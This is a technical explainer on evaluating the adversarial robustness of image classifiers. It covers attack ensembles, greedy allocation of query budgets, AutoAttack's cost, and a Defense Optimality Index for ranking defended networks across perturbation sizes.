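| 3 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On network 1, the other three attacks succeeded on only one image in 10,000 that targeted APGD had missed. On network 2, the four attacks combined succeeded on 217 more images than FAB, the best single attack. On network 3, FAB succeeded on no images, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best. An evaluator rarely knows in advance which of these cases a new model will resemble.

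### Why equal shares waste queries

The ℓ∞ pool that Scionis and colleagues use has four base attacks: FMN, PDPGD, and APGDmin with two different losses. Each has 15 possible runs (one ordinary run, five restarts, and nine aimed at different wrong classes), so giving all 60 runs 1,000 queries each would take 60,000 queries per input. Dividing 12,000 queries equally would give each run only 200. Some runs barely improve after 200 queries, but others need far more, and some only repeat another run's results.

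An earlier method, AutoAE, divides iterations unequally among attacks at one fixed perturbation size (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*). It builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack and number of iterations that raise the success rate most per extra iteration. Liu, Peng and Tang prove that the ensemble reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same total number of iterations.

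The proof relies on diminishing returns, since an attack can't add an image that the ensemble already fools. Adding every attack in the best possible ensemble would close the remaining shortfall in T iterations, so at least one of those attacks must close at least 1/T of the shortfall per iteration. The greedy choice does at least as well, so a choice that uses t iterations multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − t/T. After T iterations, at most 1/e of the original shortfall is left.

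This guarantee covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble. On the ten top-ranked ℓ∞ defenses for CIFAR-10, the finished ensemble lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points more than AutoAttack did.

### The greedy rule for distances

Scionis and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole robustness curve:

1. Run every attack in the pool for up to 1,000 queries per input on a set of reference models, and record the smallest distance found after every 10 queries.
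2. Start with an empty ensemble.
3. For each run, consider raising its allocation to any higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000. Use the recorded distances to calculate how much the ensemble's optimality score, averaged over the models, would rise.
4. Divide each rise by the number of extra queries, and make the change with the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no affordable change improves the score. Save the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input.

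A restart can receive queries only if the ordinary run also receives some. A run that targets one wrong class can't receive more queries than the run that targets the next more likely class. Each saved ensemble contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later.

The distances recorded at 100 queries come from runs planned for 1,000. Since step sizes depend on the planned length, anyone using these allocations should start a 1,000-query run and stop it early.

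### Two greedy choices

Suppose the pool has two attacks, P and R, each limited to 200 queries, and a single reference model that classifies four inputs correctly.

| Input | P after 100 | P after 200 | R after 100 | R after 200 | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The largest frontier distance is 10, so an input with distance d contributes 10 − d to the total, or nothing if d is above 10. The frontier's total is 9 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 20. P's total after 100 queries is 8 + 5 = 13, which gives a score of 13/20 = 0.65.

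| Change | First choice: new score | First choice: rise per 100 queries | Second choice: new score | Second choice: rise per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to 100 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
| P to 200 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| R to 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| R to 200 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The rule first gives P 100 queries because they raise the score most per query, even though R has the highest score after 200 queries. It then gives R 200 queries at once. A rule that could add only 100 queries at a time would have chosen P again, because R's first 100 would add less to the score than another 100 for P. The ensemble now scores 0.95 with 300 of the 400 possible queries.

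With a limit of 200 queries, the rule does worse. After P's first 100 queries, only 100 remain and R needs 200, so the rule extends P and ends at 0.75. R alone would have scored 0.85, and equal shares 0.70. Scionis and colleagues call their procedure a heuristic and don't offer a guarantee like AutoAE's.

In the finished ensembles, an attack's individual rank is a poor guide to what it adds. DDN tied for first in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, but it receives no queries in any of the ℓ2 ensembles. ALMA, which was not among the top five in that benchmark, receives 1,000 queries in all three ℓ2 ensembles. In ℓ1, FMN's ordinary run stays at 100 queries while the total query budget rises from 4,000 to 12,000.

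### AutoAttack's varying cost

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. An image where the first attack succeeds takes about 200 queries. An image where all four fail takes at least 8,800: 200 for the first version of APGD, 1,800 for the second, at least 1,800 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack.

The average cost therefore depends on the model's robustness. Across 30 models and three norms, Scionis and colleagues measured between 183 and 7,566 queries per input. Their figures closely fit a straight line, with about 190 queries at zero robust accuracy and about 96 more for each percentage point.

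Separate counts of forward and backward passes show a similar pattern. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recorded 51.2 million forward and 12.9 million backward passes on a CIFAR-10 network with 65.88% robust accuracy, a total of 6,410 queries for each of the 10,000 test images. On a network with 1.35% robust accuracy, the attack used only 540 queries per image.

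Their own method saves queries by dividing them unequally among images. At each restart, it uses the loss to identify the images that look hardest to fool and drops a growing share of them. On average, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, with about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. Dropping hard images works for measuring a success rate at one perturbation size, but it would distort a mean distance, because those images contribute most to the mean and would have the loosest estimates.

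Other evaluators remove parts of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Its models are still comparable with each other because they were all evaluated the same way, but comparisons with leaderboard models are less reliable, since some adjacent entries there are less than 0.5 points apart.

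### Results on unseen models

Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 inputs per model and norm. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. AutoAttack's mean scores are averages of the published per-model figures.

| Norm | AutoAttack's mean optimality | Ensemble's mean optimality | Models where the ensemble's optimality is at least as high | Models where it leaves no more inputs correct at the standard size |
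|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.978 | 0.989 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.992 | 0.996 | 10 | 5 |

In ℓ2, the 4,000-query ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on 12 models. In ℓ∞, even the largest ensemble beat AutoAttack at the standard size on only one model and tied on four. On the other eight, AutoAttack fooled the model on one to nine more inputs per thousand, using 3,244 to 6,687 queries compared with the ensemble's 12,000.

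AutoAttack has an advantage at the standard perturbation size because it uses all its queries there, while the ensemble also reduces distances far above or below that size. Estimating a curve with AutoAttack requires a separate run at each size. For a model with 85% accuracy, ten runs at evenly spaced points on the curve would take roughly 40,000 queries per input. AutoAttack is therefore the better choice for estimating a single ℓ∞ accuracy, and the ensemble is better for estimating a curve.

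The ensembles' average scores differed by less than 0.004 between the models used to build them and the held-out models. The allocations therefore seem to transfer to other models of the same kind. Most of the 30 models came from RobustBench, so the test provides little evidence about whether the allocations would transfer to an unusual defense.

### Was the comparison fair to AutoAttack?

AutoAttack returns a success or failure at one perturbation size, not a distance. To calculate its optimality, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes per model, nine of them percentiles of the frontier distances, and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then levels off, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker. Where the curve falls slowly at first and then faster, the lines lie below it and make AutoAttack look stronger.

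The loss can be as large as the differences in the table. Suppose an attack finds every frontier distance exactly, and these distances follow an exponential curve with a mean of 1 and a largest value of 7. Its score should be 1. Keeping only the start, the 10th to 90th percentiles and the end, and joining them with straight lines, raises the area under the curve from 1.00 to 1.14 and lowers the score to 0.976. Nearly all the extra area comes from the last line, which runs from 10% of inputs at a distance of 2.3 to none at 7.

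The penalty can't be this large on every model, since AutoAttack scored 0.9999 on one of them in ℓ2. The ensemble's lead in ℓ2 is also credible without the reconstruction, because it did at least as well at the standard size on all 13 models. Its lead in ℓ∞ is less than 0.01 and disappears at the standard size, so it could come from joining the points with straight lines. A fairer test would sample the ensemble's curve at the same ten sizes and join those points the same way.

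The attack frontier excludes AutoAttack's results, but this is a smaller problem for this comparison. On any one model, both scores have the same denominator, so the frontier can change their order only by changing the cut-off. The omission can still make both methods look closer to the optimum than they are, because the frontier distance is too large for any input where AutoAttack finds a nearer adversarial example than the whole pool does.

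### How rankings change with perturbation size

The order of the models can change with the perturbation size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of robust training. These are the percentages of test images that each network got wrong at three ℓ∞ sizes:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
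|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38 | 68 | 92 |
| Robust loss | 43 | 57 | 73 |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 42 | 63 | 84 |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 54 | 74 | 91 |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at a perturbation size of 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two non-overlapping sets of perturbation sizes, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust than the other at every size in the first set and less robust at every size in the second.

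Scionis and colleagues ranked models with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of this movement has little to do with robustness. At very small sizes, the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones, nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero. In ℓ∞, the group observed only one pair of models change order beyond the standard size.

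### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing a perturbation size. For each input, they take the largest distance that the ensemble found on any model in the pool. These distances form the defense frontier. A model's index is the area under its own robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve.

For example, suppose the ensemble finds distances of 0, 2 and 4 on model X and 1, 3 and 1 on model Y. The frontier distances are 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8. X has an index of 6/8 = 0.75, and Y has 5/8 = 0.625.

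Since the area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, the index ranks models in the same order as their mean distances. Adding a model can lower the existing models' indices but can't change their order, whereas adding an attack can change the order of the existing attacks' optimality scores. The index also has the weaknesses of a mean. It combines ordinary accuracy with robustness, and a few very large distances can outweigh many small ones. For example, X ranks first here although Y needs a larger perturbation on two of the three inputs.

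With the 12,000-query ensembles, the networks' ranking differed greatly between norms. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations ranked first in ℓ∞, with an index of 0.877, but 16th of 20 in ℓ2, 14th in ℓ1 and 13th in ℓ0. A network trained against ℓ1 perturbations ranked first in ℓ1 and third in both ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th in ℓ∞.

The query budget mattered less. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The order could still be wrong, because all three ensembles use the same kinds of attack and can overestimate the same model's robustness.

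### Rejecting a model early

The nested ensembles allow a shortcut for checking whether a new model improves on a reference model. The evaluator has already attacked the reference with 12,000 queries per input, and attacks the new model on the same inputs with 4,000 each. If the new model's curve lies below the reference's everywhere, Scionis and colleagues reject the new model. They conclude that nothing can reverse the result, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve.

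The rule is correct about the new model, but more queries can also lower the reference's curve. Suppose the estimated mean distances are 2.5 for the new model and 3.0 for the reference. The true means could be 2.4 and 2.0, in which case the new model is more robust. The rule shows only that the new model can't beat the reference's current estimate, which is enough to keep it below that entry on a leaderboard but not to conclude that it is less robust.

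A certified lower bound on the reference's mean distance would settle the question. If a verifier proved that this mean is at least 2.6, the new model's true mean would have to be smaller, because it is at most 2.5. The verifier needn't succeed on every input, because the evaluator can count each failure as zero and still have a valid lower bound on the mean. To reject the new model at every perturbation size, the evaluator would need to show that its estimated curve lies below the reference's certified curve, not just below the reference's estimated curve.

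Verifiers can't handle most of the networks in such benchmarks, so the evaluator usually has to judge how large an error is plausible. In the paper's example, the two ℓ∞ indexes are 0.877 and 0.456. Their order is wrong only if the ensemble overestimated the reference's mean distance by a factor of at least 1.9, which is unlikely unless the reference masks its gradients. The second and third models in the same ranking have indexes of 0.838 and 0.837, so an overestimate of 0.2% could reverse their order.

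### Adding black-box methods

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defenses that obscure gradients. AutoAttack is partly protected from this problem because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Square Attack did best on network 3 above. It also beat the three white-box attacks on eight of nine MNIST networks and tied on the ninth.

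The greedy rule needs only distances and query counts, so Scionis and colleagues say that adding black-box attacks would require no more than a broader definition of a query. In practice, the evaluator would have to make several other changes:

- **Distances:** RayS returns a distance for each input, but Square Attack would need a search over perturbation sizes.
- **Longer runs:** The limit of 1,000 queries per run is too low. AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000, and RayS can need even more on defended networks.
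- **Different reference models:** If gradients work well on every reference model, a black-box attack will add almost nothing to the average score and the rule won't select it.

A black-box attack could be worth including even if it improves the score on only one reference model. Suppose it uses 5,000 queries and raises the score by 0.3 on one of 17 models. That raises the average by 0.018, or 0.00035 per 100 queries. In ℓ∞, increasing the white-box budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the held-out average by only 0.0028, or 0.000035 per 100 queries. The black-box attack would therefore add about ten times as much per query as the extra white-box runs did.

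The evaluator would also have to record the new attack's distances on every reference model before applying the rule to it. One 10,000-query run on 1,000 inputs for each of 17 models takes 170 million forward passes, which the finished ensemble's query budget does not include. Keeping the white-box ensemble as it is and reserving some queries for the label-only check described earlier takes fewer passes.
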